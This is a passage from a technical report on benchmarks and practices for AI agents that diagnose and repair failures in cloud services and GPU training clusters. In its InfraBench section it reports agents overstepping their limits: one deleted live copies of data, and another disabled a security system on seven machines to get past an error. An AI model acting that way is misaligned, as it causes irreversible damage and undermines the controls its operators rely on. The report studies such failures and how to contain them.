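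An agent can also name the right cause without enough evidence to confirm it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) compared the evidence agents collected with the evidence needed to confirm the fault in 754 cases on two applications. The best accuracy was 78% on one application and 68% on the other. But GPT-5 gave the right answer without all the necessary evidence in 33.1% of cases on the first and 29.4% on the second. Some of these answers may have been guesses, which is a problem if an engineer is about to act on them.

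### Diagnosis and repair on a live system

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) lets agents change the system as well as examine it. Its 90 problems use running applications with faults in the application, the operating system and the hardware. It also adds unrelated disturbances, such as a program that crashes and restarts by itself. AIOpsLab, an earlier live benchmark, splits each incident into detecting, locating, explaining and repairing the failure, and scores each part separately. In SREGym, the agent handles the whole incident, submitting a diagnosis and later a repair.

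One problem is a retry storm, in which a program waits only 50 milliseconds for a connection and retries up to 30 times, while users send 3,000 requests per second. A short burst of processor load makes requests time out. If every request then used all its retries, the service would receive 3,000 × 31 = 93,000 attempts per second. The overload continues after the processor load returns to normal, so an agent that looks only for a component that is still broken may miss that the retry setting is the cause.

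A language model grades each diagnosis by answering nine yes-or-no questions about where the fault began, what it was and how far it spread. It agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 diagnoses. Mostly automatic checks of the running system test whether the repair worked. Success rates ranged from 38.1% to 72.6% for diagnosis and from 40.4% to 78.5% for repair, depending on the agent and model. Agents did well on application faults but much worse on some other kinds, with differences of up to 40% in the combined results. When two faults occurred together, agents often found only one.

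| Benchmark | What the agent works on | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | recorded telemetry, 335 failures | 34.9% (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| ITBench-AA | saved snapshots, 59 incidents | 56.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Cloud-OpsBench | replayed snapshots, 754 cases | 78% and 68% on two applications |
| SREGym | live systems, 90 problems | 72.6% for diagnosis, 78.5% for repair |

All four concentrate on telemetry. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tests models on engineers' written reports of what they have noticed and tried, drawn from five cloud systems.

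### Bugs in distributed software

Even when the faulty service is known, an engineer often still has to find the faulty code. *DistDebug-Bench*, by Jiang and colleagues, tests whether agents can find it, using 120 real bugs. The agent gets the original bug report, any logs that came with it and the code as it was before the fix, and names the blocks of code that caused the failure. The main score is the share of those blocks that it finds.

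GPT-6 Astra scored highest at 72.6%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 71.8%. On average, fewer than half of the blocks that either model named were correct, so an engineer would still have to pick out the correct ones. On bugs without a usable stack trace, Astra found 94.8% of the blocks when the bug report named the faulty function, but 65.6% when it named neither the function nor its file. Failures in large training runs usually resemble the second case, because a timeout message rarely mentions the faulty code.

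Jiang and colleagues call the most common problem tunnel vision, meaning that agents settle on an early explanation and keep looking for evidence to support it. For one bug in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates servers, the reported trouble occurred while the servers were electing a leader. Agents searched the election code, but the fault was in the shutdown code, which kept old data in memory.

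The team tried to measure tunnel vision in 124 recorded runs. In only 26, the final answer lay entirely outside the first two source files the agent opened. This measure is rough, because an agent that starts in the right file has no reason to leave it. The final answer lay outside those first two files in 17 of the 44 unsuccessful runs, compared with 9 of the 80 successful ones. Most of the runs also came from a scaffold that the team tested only with two older models. The individual cases are better evidence of tunnel vision than this measure.

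A poor diagnosis may be worse than none. In a small trial on six bugs, a second agent tried to repair the code. It edited the right block in 50% of attempts when given a good diagnosis, 11% when given none and 0% when given a poor one.

*DDBench* tests how much agents benefit from better evidence. For each of its 60 bugs, the agent has to write a repair that passes a hidden test. Ten models attempted the 31 hardest bugs once from the symptoms alone and once with a few short notes, such as a crash record or a list of suspicious function calls. The notes did not contain the fix.

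| Repairs that passed | Symptoms only | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 67.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 9.7% | 48.4% |
| Average of ten models | 31.0% | 50.0% |

With the notes, GPT-5.4 did better than Opus 4.6 did without them. The gain was largest for bugs that depend on the timing of parallel operations, where the success rate rose from 30% to 75%, but there were only four such bugs. This is encouraging for training clusters, where programs such as fr_trace already condense the records of thousands of ranks into a short list of mismatches.

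Accurate notes can also mislead an agent. In 13 of the 310 pairs of runs, the agent succeeded without the notes and failed with them. In one case, the notes correctly reported that a database's disk use had grown past 512 MB. Opus 4.6 noticed that a storage setting had the same value and spent 45 of its 205 steps reading the storage code, but the fault was in a different part of the program, where a thread was stuck sending data to another server. A watchdog error in a training job can mislead an agent in the same way.

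Neither benchmark is about training failures. *DistDebug-Bench* comes closest, with 21 bugs in Ray, a framework many teams use for distributed machine learning. GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the faulty blocks in Ray and 66.6% overall, but with so few bugs the difference could be due to chance. *DDBench* runs each case in a single container, so it leaves out failures of real networks and machines.

### Repairs that last

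A service can work again while the repair is still incomplete. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents administrator rights on real or virtual machines and set them 12 tasks, such as recovering a damaged database or correcting the settings of Slurm, a job scheduler that many training clusters use. None of the tasks involves training on GPUs. The study tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold, with three attempts per task.

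Average scores ranged from 45.5% to 89.2%. Claude Fable 5 did best, but it completed only 77.8% of its attempts perfectly. Together, the agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% of those on whether a repair would last, for example after a restart, and 38.9% of those on cleanup. The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks. In one, agents usually restored the service but left a marker that listed the incident as still open.

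Some agents also caused damage. One deleted live copies of data, and another switched off a security system on seven machines because a single rule was in the way. Even inspecting a broken system can do harm. In the database task, opening the database before copying its log could destroy the evidence needed for recovery, and 13 of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once.

### Agents on training clusters

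Meta's agent for watchdog timeouts follows the procedure described earlier for the job that stopped at collective 812, from grouping the ranks to reading the code. It then proposes a small check to confirm its explanation, such as a log line just before each collective or a test that every rank has made the same decision. An engineer confirms the cause and fixes it.

Liu and colleagues use ordinary programs to find how the ranks differ and the agent to explain why. This seems sensible, because comparing thousands of records needs no judgment, while the reason for a mismatch could be anywhere in the code. They also suggest running the agent during training to look for decisions that could differ between ranks before they cause a timeout.

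AMD has published more detail in *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* (Huang and Gu, 2026), which describes general coding agents that follow written procedures for reading a job's logs, querying its metrics and profiling its speed. Metrics from the GPUs, network, processors and training are in one database with a common clock, so the agent can compare them at any moment. Of the five case studies, one is a routine speed profile and four are investigations, all on jobs with 192 GPUs in 24 nodes.

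In one case, training speed fell from about 3,293 to 2,620 tokens per second per GPU, recovered, then fell to 2,520. The agent found that four nodes were resending network data and that each change in speed matched an event on one of them. Engineers restarted the job without the four nodes, and it ran at 3,287. This is good evidence that at least one of those nodes caused the slowdown, but it doesn't show that all four were faulty.

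In another job, the software stopped receiving regular "heartbeat" signals from two processes and reported that both had crashed. But one of the two had logged the report of its own crash, which a crashed process could not have done. The agent calculated that the signals must have stopped 15 minutes before the report and checked the metrics from then on. GPUs on both nodes had been drawing about 900 watts, the same as on a healthy neighboring node, so both processes had still been training and the fault was in the heartbeat mechanism.

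The remaining two cases were less obvious. In one, a job restarted from a checkpoint ran 1% slower than an identical new job. GPU load, power and network errors were the same, but each of its nodes had about 35 active threads instead of 18. The agent traced the extra threads to communication channels that the restart had opened and never closed. A repair raised the job's speed from 3,261 to 3,290, compared with 3,295 for the new job.

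In the last case, a mixture-of-experts model slowed down from about step 450. After finding nothing wrong with the hardware, the agent noticed that a measure of how evenly tokens were spread among the experts had jumped at the same step. It concluded that the model had changed its routing and now needed more communication. This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by changing the routing.

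Attribution, one of two tools NVIDIA uses, diagnoses failed jobs with fixed rules written by engineers instead of a language model (NVIDIA, 2026). The rules compare the timing of errors to separate the original fault from its consequences. In one example, a bad link inside a node causes communication errors on many ranks, and the tool identifies the link as the cause. NVIDIA runs Attribution on millions of jobs a week. The same evidence always gives the same answer, but someone has to write a rule for each new kind of failure.

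The other tool is a group of language-model agents for operating clusters. An engineer asks a question in a chat window, and a main agent passes it to others that specialize in hardware, job recovery or monitoring. NVIDIA says the agents find causes that single-layer tools miss.

Microsoft also lets agents repair machines. According to the abstract of *Supercomputers and AI Agents for Self-Remediation at Azure High Performance Computing* (2026), a QCon AI talk scheduled for mid-December, agents now handle routine failures on Azure's AI supercomputers, and human effort stays nearly constant as the number of GPUs grows.

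### How good the operators' evidence is

These accounts all come from the operators or vendors themselves, and none gives enough evidence to estimate how often the agents are right. Meta's post gives no accuracy rate, no comparison with engineers working alone and no failed case, and its one example is a simplified composite. AMD's usefully gives speeds before and after two repairs, but it also lacks an accuracy rate and a comparison with engineers, and all five of its cases end in success. NVIDIA's summaries of its two posts mention the scale of use and lessons from production, but no accuracy figure. The abstract of the Azure talk has no figures.

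AMD's five cases were not a random sample, and Huang and Gu say that several needed repeated analysis and correction. The team then added what it had learned to the agent's procedures, so the current agent would have to be tested on new incidents. Even with randomly chosen cases, five successes would prove little, because an agent that is right 55% of the time has a 5% chance of solving five in a row (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Showing with the same confidence that an agent is right at least 99% of the time would take about 300 successes without a failure.

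*Plumbline*, Amazon's search for silent software errors, is more informative because it reports how many problems the agents traced to the code. But the agents had reference implementations to compare against, which engineers rarely have when a job hangs.

### What should carry over from cloud services

| | Cloud service | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Synchrony | many requests are independent | every rank waits for the slowest |
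| Spread of symptoms | along the service graph | to all ranks, often within one step |
| Telemetry | different records from each service | similar records from thousands of ranks |
| Known causes | testers inject the fault or confirm it afterwards | engineers often restart without finding the cause |
| Cost of a wrong action | outage or lost data for users | idle GPUs, lost steps or a damaged model |

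The basic method should carry over, because in both settings an agent has to build a timeline, separate causes from consequences, look for evidence against its first idea and choose what to read. OpenRCA's data averages about 0.2 GB per case, or roughly 50 million tokens, which is too much for an agent to read in full. A large training job can produce far more, so ordinary programs have to condense the data before an agent reads it.

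Faults can be harder to locate in a synchronous training job than in a cloud service, where the parts that still work help narrow down the fault. When a training job hangs, every rank stops, so a stopped rank reveals almost nothing. But most ranks run the same program, so an agent can compare a suspicious rank with thousands of others. AMD's agent did this when it checked a healthy neighbor's power use. Two services in an online shop are seldom similar enough for such a comparison.

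Skill at identifying the causes of cloud incidents may not carry over to training failures. The agents in SREGym were strongest on application faults, whereas hardware caused most of the interruptions in the Llama 3 run. Cloud benchmarks also contain nothing like a loss spike, a wrong gradient or a pipeline stage that waits for another. *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) warns that even among cloud systems, the best method overall may not be the best for a particular system. A high score on cloud incidents is therefore a reason to try an agent on a training cluster, but it doesn't show that the agent will be reliable there.

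It is also difficult to check a diagnosis when the true cause is unknown. A tester who has injected a fault can check the agent's answer against it, but the records of a training cluster often show only that a restart worked. An agent that learns from these records could easily take a successful restart as proof of its diagnosis.

### From naming a cause to acting on it

Diagnosis and repair can each succeed without the other. ByteDance's practice of evicting machines often works before anyone knows the cause, and an agent that finds the cause may still choose a harmful repair. How certain an agent needs to be depends on the action it would take.

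Suppose a job on 9,600 GPUs has hung, and the agent gives one machine a probability p of being faulty. If it evicts a healthy machine, eight GPUs sit idle during a day of tests, which wastes 192 GPU-hours. If it keeps a faulty one, the job hangs again, and a ten-minute wait wastes 1,600 GPU-hours. Evicting the machine is better on average when

1,600p > 192(1 − p)

or when p is above about 11%. A weak suspicion is enough. By contrast, the rollback in the earlier example used 3,733 GPU-hours, so an agent should have much better evidence before it discards 1,000 training steps. A change to the training code could do even more harm if it affects what the model learns.

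Operators therefore limit what an agent can do, most simply by letting it investigate but not act. AMD's agent runs in a container from which it cannot submit, cancel or change jobs, and engineers do that from a separate window. NVIDIA recommends read-only investigation to build trust, with the evidence visible to engineers before they act. Such limits are safer than instructions in a prompt because they still work when the agent misunderstands or ignores an instruction. But *InfraBench*'s database task shows that "read-only" access must allow only commands that actually change nothing.

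An agent that is allowed to act can be limited to a closed list of actions, such as testing a node, removing it from the job or restarting from the latest checkpoint. It then could not switch off a security system to get past an error. NVIDIA gives its agents approved tools inside a sandbox, which also restricts what they can access. The Azure abstract mentions closed action sets too, along with "evidence grounding", which presumably means that an agent must base each action on recorded evidence.

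An agent restricted to a closed list of actions can still use a permitted action too often. ByteDance calculated that a job on 1,024 machines needed four spares, so an agent that wrongly evicts four machines could leave the job without a replacement for the next real failure. A daily limit on evictions would prevent this, as would requiring a person to approve any eviction that uses the last spare.

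The Azure abstract also lists graduated autonomy and "escalation asymmetry". Under graduated autonomy, an agent starts by making recommendations and gets permission to carry out more of them as its record improves. The abstract does not define escalation asymmetry, but it probably means that an agent can always hand a case to a person easily but can't as easily take a riskier action. An agent should hand over a case when the evidence conflicts, when the same repair has already failed or when the next step can't be undone.

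Before giving an agent more freedom, an operator needs to count its right and wrong recommendations separately for each kind of action. Hundreds of correct evictions are weak evidence that it can judge a rollback. The operator also needs to check later whether each repair lasted, because a job that is running again after five minutes may still have the same fault.

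## Simulators, replayed telemetry and injected faults as cheaper tests

Testing an agent on a real run with thousands of GPUs is expensive, and a wrong action could ruin the run. Testers can instead simulate the cluster, replay the records of a past incident, or inject faults into a small cluster. These substitutes differ in which actions the agent can take and which failures they leave out.

### Simulators

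A training simulator predicts how long a step would take without running it. *Charon* (2026) describes one from ByteDance, which works in five stages:

1. It records the operations in a PyTorch model and derives those of the backward pass. Most layers are alike, so one is often enough.
2. It applies the parallelism layout by shrinking each operation to one GPU's share and inserting the collectives that the layout requires.
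3. It looks up how long each operation took on a real GPU. For sizes that nobody has measured, it uses a small statistical model, and for operations without any data, the roofline formula.
4. It calculates the time for each collective from the delay and bandwidth of every link.
5. It places everything on a timeline, slows down operations that overlap, and reads off the length of the step.

For a ring all-reduce, the fourth stage comes down to roughly

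T = 2(p − 1) × (a + S/(pb))

where p is the number of GPUs, S the size of the gradient, a the delay per message and b the bandwidth. With 16 GPUs, 2 GB of gradients, a delay of 10 microseconds and 50 GB per second, the exchange takes 75 ms. If one link in the ring runs at half speed, every round waits for it and the exchange takes 150 ms. A tester can therefore represent a slow link by changing one number, and a slow GPU by lengthening its operations.

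Charon's predicted training times were within 3.74% of the measured times on clusters of up to nearly 10,000 GPUs. Measured data made a large difference for one attention kernel, where the roofline formula was off by 32% on average and the statistical model by 2%. *SimAI* (2025) reports an average agreement of 98.1% between a simulator from Alibaba Cloud and real results.

Other simulators start from a trace, a record of every operation in a job and what it had to wait for. Recording a trace requires running the job on the cluster, so Man, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs*, generate traces of jobs that nobody has run. When they fed these to ASTRA-sim, an open simulator, its predicted run times were off by 3.53% on average. They can generate traces for 128,000 GPUs but checked them against real ones only on up to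 128, so the accuracy at the larger size is unknown.

A simulator with errors of 3% to 4% is accurate enough for rejecting a bad layout, but not for choosing between two layouts that differ by 2%, unless its error is the same for both.

Network faults need a more detailed simulation. Fast simulators treat each transfer as a steady flow and ignore queues and lost packets. According to *Supercharging Packet-level Network Simulation of Large Model Training via Memoization and Fast-Forwarding* (2026), this makes their transfer times wrong by about 20%. Simulating every packet avoids the error, but a single training step on a large cluster can take weeks to simulate that way.

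Predicting a step time also doesn't show how failures add up over a month. *SPARe* (2026) uses a different kind of simulator for this, one that moves between events such as a failed all-reduce, its detection and a restart. The simulator in *Leto* (2026) takes a schedule of failures and predicts the share of time spent on useful training. Its errors on a real cluster were 3.1% and 0.7% for two models, and the team then used it to simulate up to 131,072 GPUs. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reduces all hardware failures to five numbers, including the average time between interruptions per chip.

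An agent could use such simulators to choose a layout, a checkpoint interval or the number of spare machines. It could also practice finding a slow GPU, because Charon can produce timelines for many GPUs in the format of PyTorch's profiler. But the slow GPU would be too easy to find, because Charon leaves out random delays and changing congestion, so healthy simulated GPUs hardly differ. In one test, Charon predicted 12.98 ms for the reduce-scatters in both passes, while the real ones took 13.88 ms in the forward pass and 14.50 ms in the backward pass.

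These simulators calculate times and memory, not weights or losses, so they can't produce a loss spike or a corrupted gradient. They also can't reproduce a hang caused by mismatched collectives, because they insert the collectives themselves and always match them correctly.

### Replayed telemetry

In a replay, the agent investigates a past incident by querying its records. It might ask for the network errors on node 12 between 14:00 and 14:10 and get what the monitoring system stored. A replay tests whether the agent knows where to look, which a logbook item with a fixed set of facts does not. In *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis*, Cai, Nie and colleagues (2026) offer more than 500 expert-labeled cases from cloud services and criticize earlier benchmarks for scoring only the final answer. Testers who log the agent's queries can also score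 the steps it took.

An agent working from replayed telemetry can't test a repair. Suppose it concludes that node 12 has a bad network card and wants to restart the job without it. If the engineers restarted with all nodes, the telemetry doesn't show how the job would have run without node 12. Testers can compare the agent's proposal with what the engineers did, but they can't see whether the restart would have worked. For the same reason, the agent can't repeat a training step on another machine to tell a defective chip from a bug.

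Missing records are another limit. Slow nodes, such as those on the 504-GPU cluster in *From Detection to Recovery*, may produce no error code. In one failure at Meta, the training framework's error logs did not show the cause, and Si and colleagues found a faulty network card only by tracing the collectives. An agent with only those logs could not have solved the case. Testers can't always fill such gaps later. *DDBench* notes that re-running a single process does not reliably recover evidence such as cluster logs.

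Even when records are complete, a program that condenses them can remove the important clue. In *When Log Parsing Removes What Matters*, Cui, Tian and colleagues (2026) injected faults into short jobs on two GPUs and asked GPT-5.4 whether each job's communication log looked normal. They first showed the model one example each of a normal run, a run that ran out of memory, and a run with a slow GPU. They gave it the logs either in full or after a standard tool had replaced variable details, such as rank numbers, with placeholders.

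| Input | Out-of-memory runs found | Slow-GPU runs found | False alarms | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condensed logs | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 0 of 50 | $0.01 |
| Full logs | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 0 of 50 | $0.10 |

In an out-of-memory run that the team examined, rank 1 had never logged its normal shutdown. Without the rank numbers, the model could no longer detect this. Full logs are impractical for large jobs, though. A prompt with one full log had about 13,800 tokens, or 6,900 per GPU, so an equally short job on 16,384 GPUs would produce about 113 million tokens. The program that condenses the records therefore has to keep the differences between ranks, and a replay tests that program along with the agent.

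### Injected faults on a small cluster

On a real cluster, the agent can try a repair and see what happens, and the testers know the cause because they created it. One GPU is not enough. Agarwal and Ekbal (2026), in *GPUAlert*, reproduced 12 kinds of failure on a single GPU but had to use sample messages for communication errors, which need at least two ranks. Simple text rules classified the 12 reproduced kinds almost perfectly, so failures with a clear error message are a poor test of an agent. Several other faults are harder to diagnose:

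- **Killing or freezing a rank.** The launcher reports a killed process, while a frozen one makes the job hang.
- **Slowing a GPU.** Testers can lower its clock speed or add a delay before each collective. A delay in the training code gives the answer away to any agent that reads the code, so lowering the clock speed from outside is better.
- **Dropping packets.** On an ordinary network, Linux can discard a chosen share of a node's packets. Many training clusters use RDMA, in which network cards bypass the operating system, so there testers need to cause the loss in the cards or switches.
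- **Flipping bits.** The effect depends on the bit. In BF16, flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.001 gives about 3.4 × 10³⁵, while flipping the lowest bit changes the number by less than 1%. A random flip also doesn't imitate the way real defects depend on the input.
- **Mismatching collectives.** One rank calls an all-gather while the others call an all-reduce, or it passes data of the wrong size.

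The largest precedent is Meta's test of its hang-tracing tool, which used about 1,500 injected failures. Salpekar and colleagues report that the tool's rare errors typically came from cases where it was hard to tell whether the sender or the receiver was at fault. The test validated a diagnostic tool, not an agent, and every injected failure caused a hang, whereas communication timeouts were only 9% of interruptions in the real 32,000-GPU job.

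*SCOUT* covers more kinds of fault with only 16 GPUs in two servers. The tool passed all 150 tests with hangs and delayed input, located all 344 numerical errors in one series of tests, and raised no alarm in 30 fault-free runs. Its developer warns that these faults, injected in software, don't show how many physical failures the tool would catch.

### A test with twelve cases

An agent can be tested on the same amount of hardware with a job that trains a model of about a billion weights on two nodes of eight GPUs. With a tensor-parallel degree of 2 and two pipeline stages, each replica fills four GPUs, so every node holds two replicas and the gradients cross the network. Four replicas make it possible to identify a faulty one because it differs from the other three, whereas a mismatch between only two would not show which was wrong.

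| Case | What the testers do | Alert to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | kill one rank | job stopped |
| 2 | freeze one rank | job hangs |
| 3 | make one rank leave the training loop a step early | job hangs |
| 4 | give one rank the wrong data size for a collective | job hangs |
| 5 | lower one GPU's clock speed | steps are slow |
| 6 | delay data loading on one rank | steps are slow |
| 7 | drop 1% of one node's packets | steps are slow |
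| 8 | corrupt 32 neighboring gradients on one GPU, repeatedly | loss spikes |
| 9 | clip some gradients on only one GPU of each tensor-parallel pair | saved model scores badly |
| 10 | lower one GPU's clock speed and drop packets on the other node | steps are slow |
| 11 | no fault: a planned data change raises the loss | loss jumped |
| 12 | no fault: checkpoint saves lengthen some steps | some steps are slow |

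Case 8 imitates an incident at Meta in which 32 consecutive weights, out of two trillion, suddenly jumped. Case 9 reproduces the BLOOM bug and starts from an already damaged checkpoint because the harm takes thousands of steps to appear. The healthy controls test for false alarms, which can be very common. When Cui and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 written rules instead of examples, it flagged 49 of 50 healthy runs.

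The agent can read the code, logs and metrics, and it can stop, change and restart the job. The programs that inject hardware faults run outside its reach. Each case has 15 minutes of normal training, up to 60 minutes for the agent, and 15 minutes to see whether the fault returns. The score for a case is

score = C × E − H

- C is 1 if the agent names both the faulty part and what is wrong with it, and 0.5 if it gets only one right. In a healthy control, C is 1 for reporting no fault.
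- E is the share of the necessary evidence that the agent collected, from a list the testers wrote beforehand.
- H is the number of GPU-hours the agent's wrong actions wasted, divided by 16 and capped at 1. Deleting the only good checkpoint counts as 1.

In case 7, the evidence might be many resent packets on one node, few on the other, and normal GPU speeds. An agent that checks all three and names the cause scores 1. Another agent checks only the first and names the same cause, but before that it restarts the job needlessly, stopping it for 15 minutes. The restart wastes 4 GPU-hours, so the agent scores 1/3 − 4/16, or 0.08. On 16,384 GPUs, the same 15 minutes would waste 4,096 GPU-hours.

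One pass through the test takes 12 × 1.5 × 16 = 288 GPU-hours, so an hour on 16,384 GPUs is enough compute for 56 passes. But twelve cases give only a rough result. If an agent solves half of them, the standard error is about 14 percentage points. Ten versions of each case, with different ranks, times and severities, would reduce this to about 5 points if the versions are different enough to count as independent. Running all 120 would take 2,880 GPU-hours, or less than 11 minutes on the large cluster.

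Some versions of the test should include an alert that names the wrong part. *FaulT-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on emulated computer networks, includes reports that name the wrong device or cause. It runs on one workstation, and a full pass costs about $165 in model fees.

### Which failures each method can reproduce

| Failure | Simulator | Replayed telemetry | Injection on 16 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
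| Layout runs out of memory | yes | yes | yes, for small models |
| Crashed rank | only the lost time | yes | yes |
| Mismatched collectives | no | if the system saved call stacks or collective records | yes |
| Slow GPU | yes, without normal variation | if someone recorded its speed | yes |
| Packet loss | only packet by packet | if someone recorded network errors | yes |
| Congestion among thousands of nodes | partly | partly | no |
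| Defective chip | no | rarely, because few jobs save the wrong values | only an imitation |
| Silent software bug | no | partly | yes, if it appears at this scale |
| Loss spike | no | yes, but only with the engineers' response | in small models |
| Weeks of repeated failures | yes, as a schedule | yes | no |
| Effect of the agent's repair | only for faults it models | no | yes |

Each method covers some of what the others miss. A replay from a large job is a better test of handling too much data, because an agent can read all the logs of a 16-GPU job but not those of a large cluster. Live injection is a better test of repairs. Neither a replay nor a 16-GPU test can show how a new repair, such as a change to how the ranks connect at startup, would work on thousands of GPUs.

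### Does the substitute predict real performance?

Charon's developers compared predicted step times with measured ones, and Meta compared its tool's answers with the servers it had disrupted. Neither comparison shows whether an agent that does well on a substitute would also do well on a real incident. To find out, an operator could let several agents investigate the same real incidents with read-only access, score them once engineers have confirmed the causes, and compare the ranking with the one from the substitute. For n agents without ties, the rank correlation is

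ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between an agent's two ranks. Suppose six agents take both tests, and the only differences are that first and second place are swapped, as are fifth and sixth. Then Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.89. Chance would produce an agreement at least this close about once in 60 tries.

The operator should also calculate the correlation separately for hangs, slow jobs and numerical errors. A substitute could rank agents correctly on hangs, which are easy to inject, but wrongly on defective chips, which it can only imitate. Even a perfect ranking would not show how often the best agent is right on a real cluster. For that, the operator needs the agents' success rates on the real incidents, which must include those that engineers found hard to explain.

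## Whether this work will be automated early or late

Agents already tune training recipes and help investigate failures, mostly under an engineer's supervision. It is less clear whether they will take over this work before or after the rest of AI research. There are good arguments for both, and the answer probably differs between tasks such as tuning a recipe and deciding whether to roll back a run.

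### Reasons to expect early automation

Training speed is easy to measure. An agent can change a setting, run a few training steps and see whether throughput rose, as ATTUNE does in production at Amazon. It can repeat this many times without asking anyone. But a change that speeds up training can also produce a worse model, and no equally quick test rules that out.

The evidence engineers read after a failure is mostly text and numbers, which a language model can process directly. However, telemetry contains only what someone chose to record. Marin's engineers had to repeat one run with extra logging to explain why its loss was rising.

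Small gains are also worth a lot at this scale. Llama 3's 54 days on 16,384 GPUs is about 21 million GPU-hours, so making the run 1% faster would have saved about 210,000 GPU-hours, or $420,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. ATTUNE's campaigns on GLM-4.5 used less than 1% as many GPU-hours on average, so a search like that is worth trying even if it rarely helps.

The same arithmetic is a reason to keep the engineers. If they prevent a 1% loss that an agent would have missed, the savings probably cover several people's pay for those 54 days. Expensive hardware is therefore a reason to use agents early as assistants, but not to replace engineers with slightly worse agents.

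The laboratories own the logs, code and clusters, so they can replay old incidents, inject faults and train agents on the results, which outside researchers mostly can't do. But many of the laboratories' records end with a successful restart and no confirmed cause.

### Reasons to expect late automation

Serious failures are rare, so an agent has few of them to learn from. Only three of the interruptions to Llama 3's training needed significant manual work, or about 20 in a year of continuous training. An agent can also learn from hangs in smaller jobs and from injected faults. These make up for the shortage of examples for most hangs, but not for faults that appear only at full scale, such as Foreman's checkpoint crashes.

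Trials also use a lot of compute. In many benchmarks an agent can try 20 changes and keep the best. On 16,384 GPUs, 20 restarts of ten minutes each would use about 55,000 GPU-hours. An agent can avoid much of this by choosing smaller checks, such as recomputing the loss from a saved checkpoint, but then it needs the diagnostic skill that trial and error would have made unnecessary.

Some of what engineers know is not written down. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring a large run as particularly tricky because it relies on rules of thumb and interventions made on the spot. A company can record more of this knowledge. The Chinese team that built *ZGCM-1*, an open language model (He, Liang and colleagues, 2026), has an agent that records the team's meetings and passes the resulting tasks to other agents, and it saves scripts and debugging histories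 for later use. But written lessons can be wrong, as some in ATTUNE's catalog were.

The cause of a failure may lie outside the training code, such as the diagnostic program that slowed down a job at ByteDance, and another team may be responsible for it. An agent might do better than an engineer here because it can read several teams' code and change records in minutes, but only if those teams give it access.

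The need for physical repairs is a weaker argument for late automation, because the training job can usually continue on a spare machine while a technician replaces a broken cable or GPU.

The risk of an expensive mistake is harder to dismiss. Checkpoints limit the damage if somebody notices the mistake soon, but a bad change to the optimizer could spoil weeks of training before anyone notices, so operators will want proof that an agent is very reliable. By the earlier estimate, showing 99% reliability takes roughly 300 successes in a row, and one cluster with 20 hard cases a year would need 15 years to supply them. Pooling cases from several companies or injecting faults would shorten this, provided those cases resemble the ones the agent will face.

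### What developers report about their own agents

OpenAI stated in February 2026 that early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex had helped debug the model's own training. This is direct evidence that agents take part in this work, but it doesn't show how many faults the model found or how often it was wrong. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI also said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues add that OpenAI's 81-page system card does not mention this contribution.

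In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI's definition covers research tasks in general, so a system could meet it without ever having kept a large training run going.

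Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published the same month, gives a more detailed measure. Its R&D Automation Index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where AI at least collaborates, and none was at AL5.

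The 26% combines all kinds of research and development. If infrastructure made up a tenth of the work, Claude could be leading all of it or none of it and the total could still be 26%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is no more specific, because it puts infrastructure in the same broad category as writing code. The index also relies on the company's own records, such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

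METR, an outside organization, assessed the same company in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can check only part of the reasoning behind them. METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

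Of these accounts, only *ZGCM-1* clearly separates infrastructure from other work. The team gave its agents tools to submit jobs, change resource settings and read logs on its cluster. It reports that the agents can launch experiments, diagnose failures and adjust settings without human help. In one example, agents measured how data moved through the storage system and changed the training software to load it faster. The team calls the improvement substantial but gives no figure.

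Nine core contributors then rated how independently AI could do 11 kinds of work. At level 2, AI follows procedures people have specified. At level 3, it manages routine work but needs approval for important decisions. At level 4, it plans and carries out the work within goals people set, and at level 5 it would also choose the goals. The table shows average ratings for seven of the 11 kinds of work, calculated from the individual ratings.

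| Work | Average rating | Range | Level the team agreed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and monitoring experiments | 4.0 | 3 to 5 | 4 |
| Deploying models | 3.8 | 2 to 4 | 4 |
| Designing kernels | 3.7 | 3 to 4 | 3 |
| Managing the computing platform | 3.6 | 2 to 4 | 3 |
| Designing training and serving frameworks | 2.6 | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Designing learning algorithms | 2.0 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| Designing the model's architecture | 1.9 | 1 to 3 | 2 |

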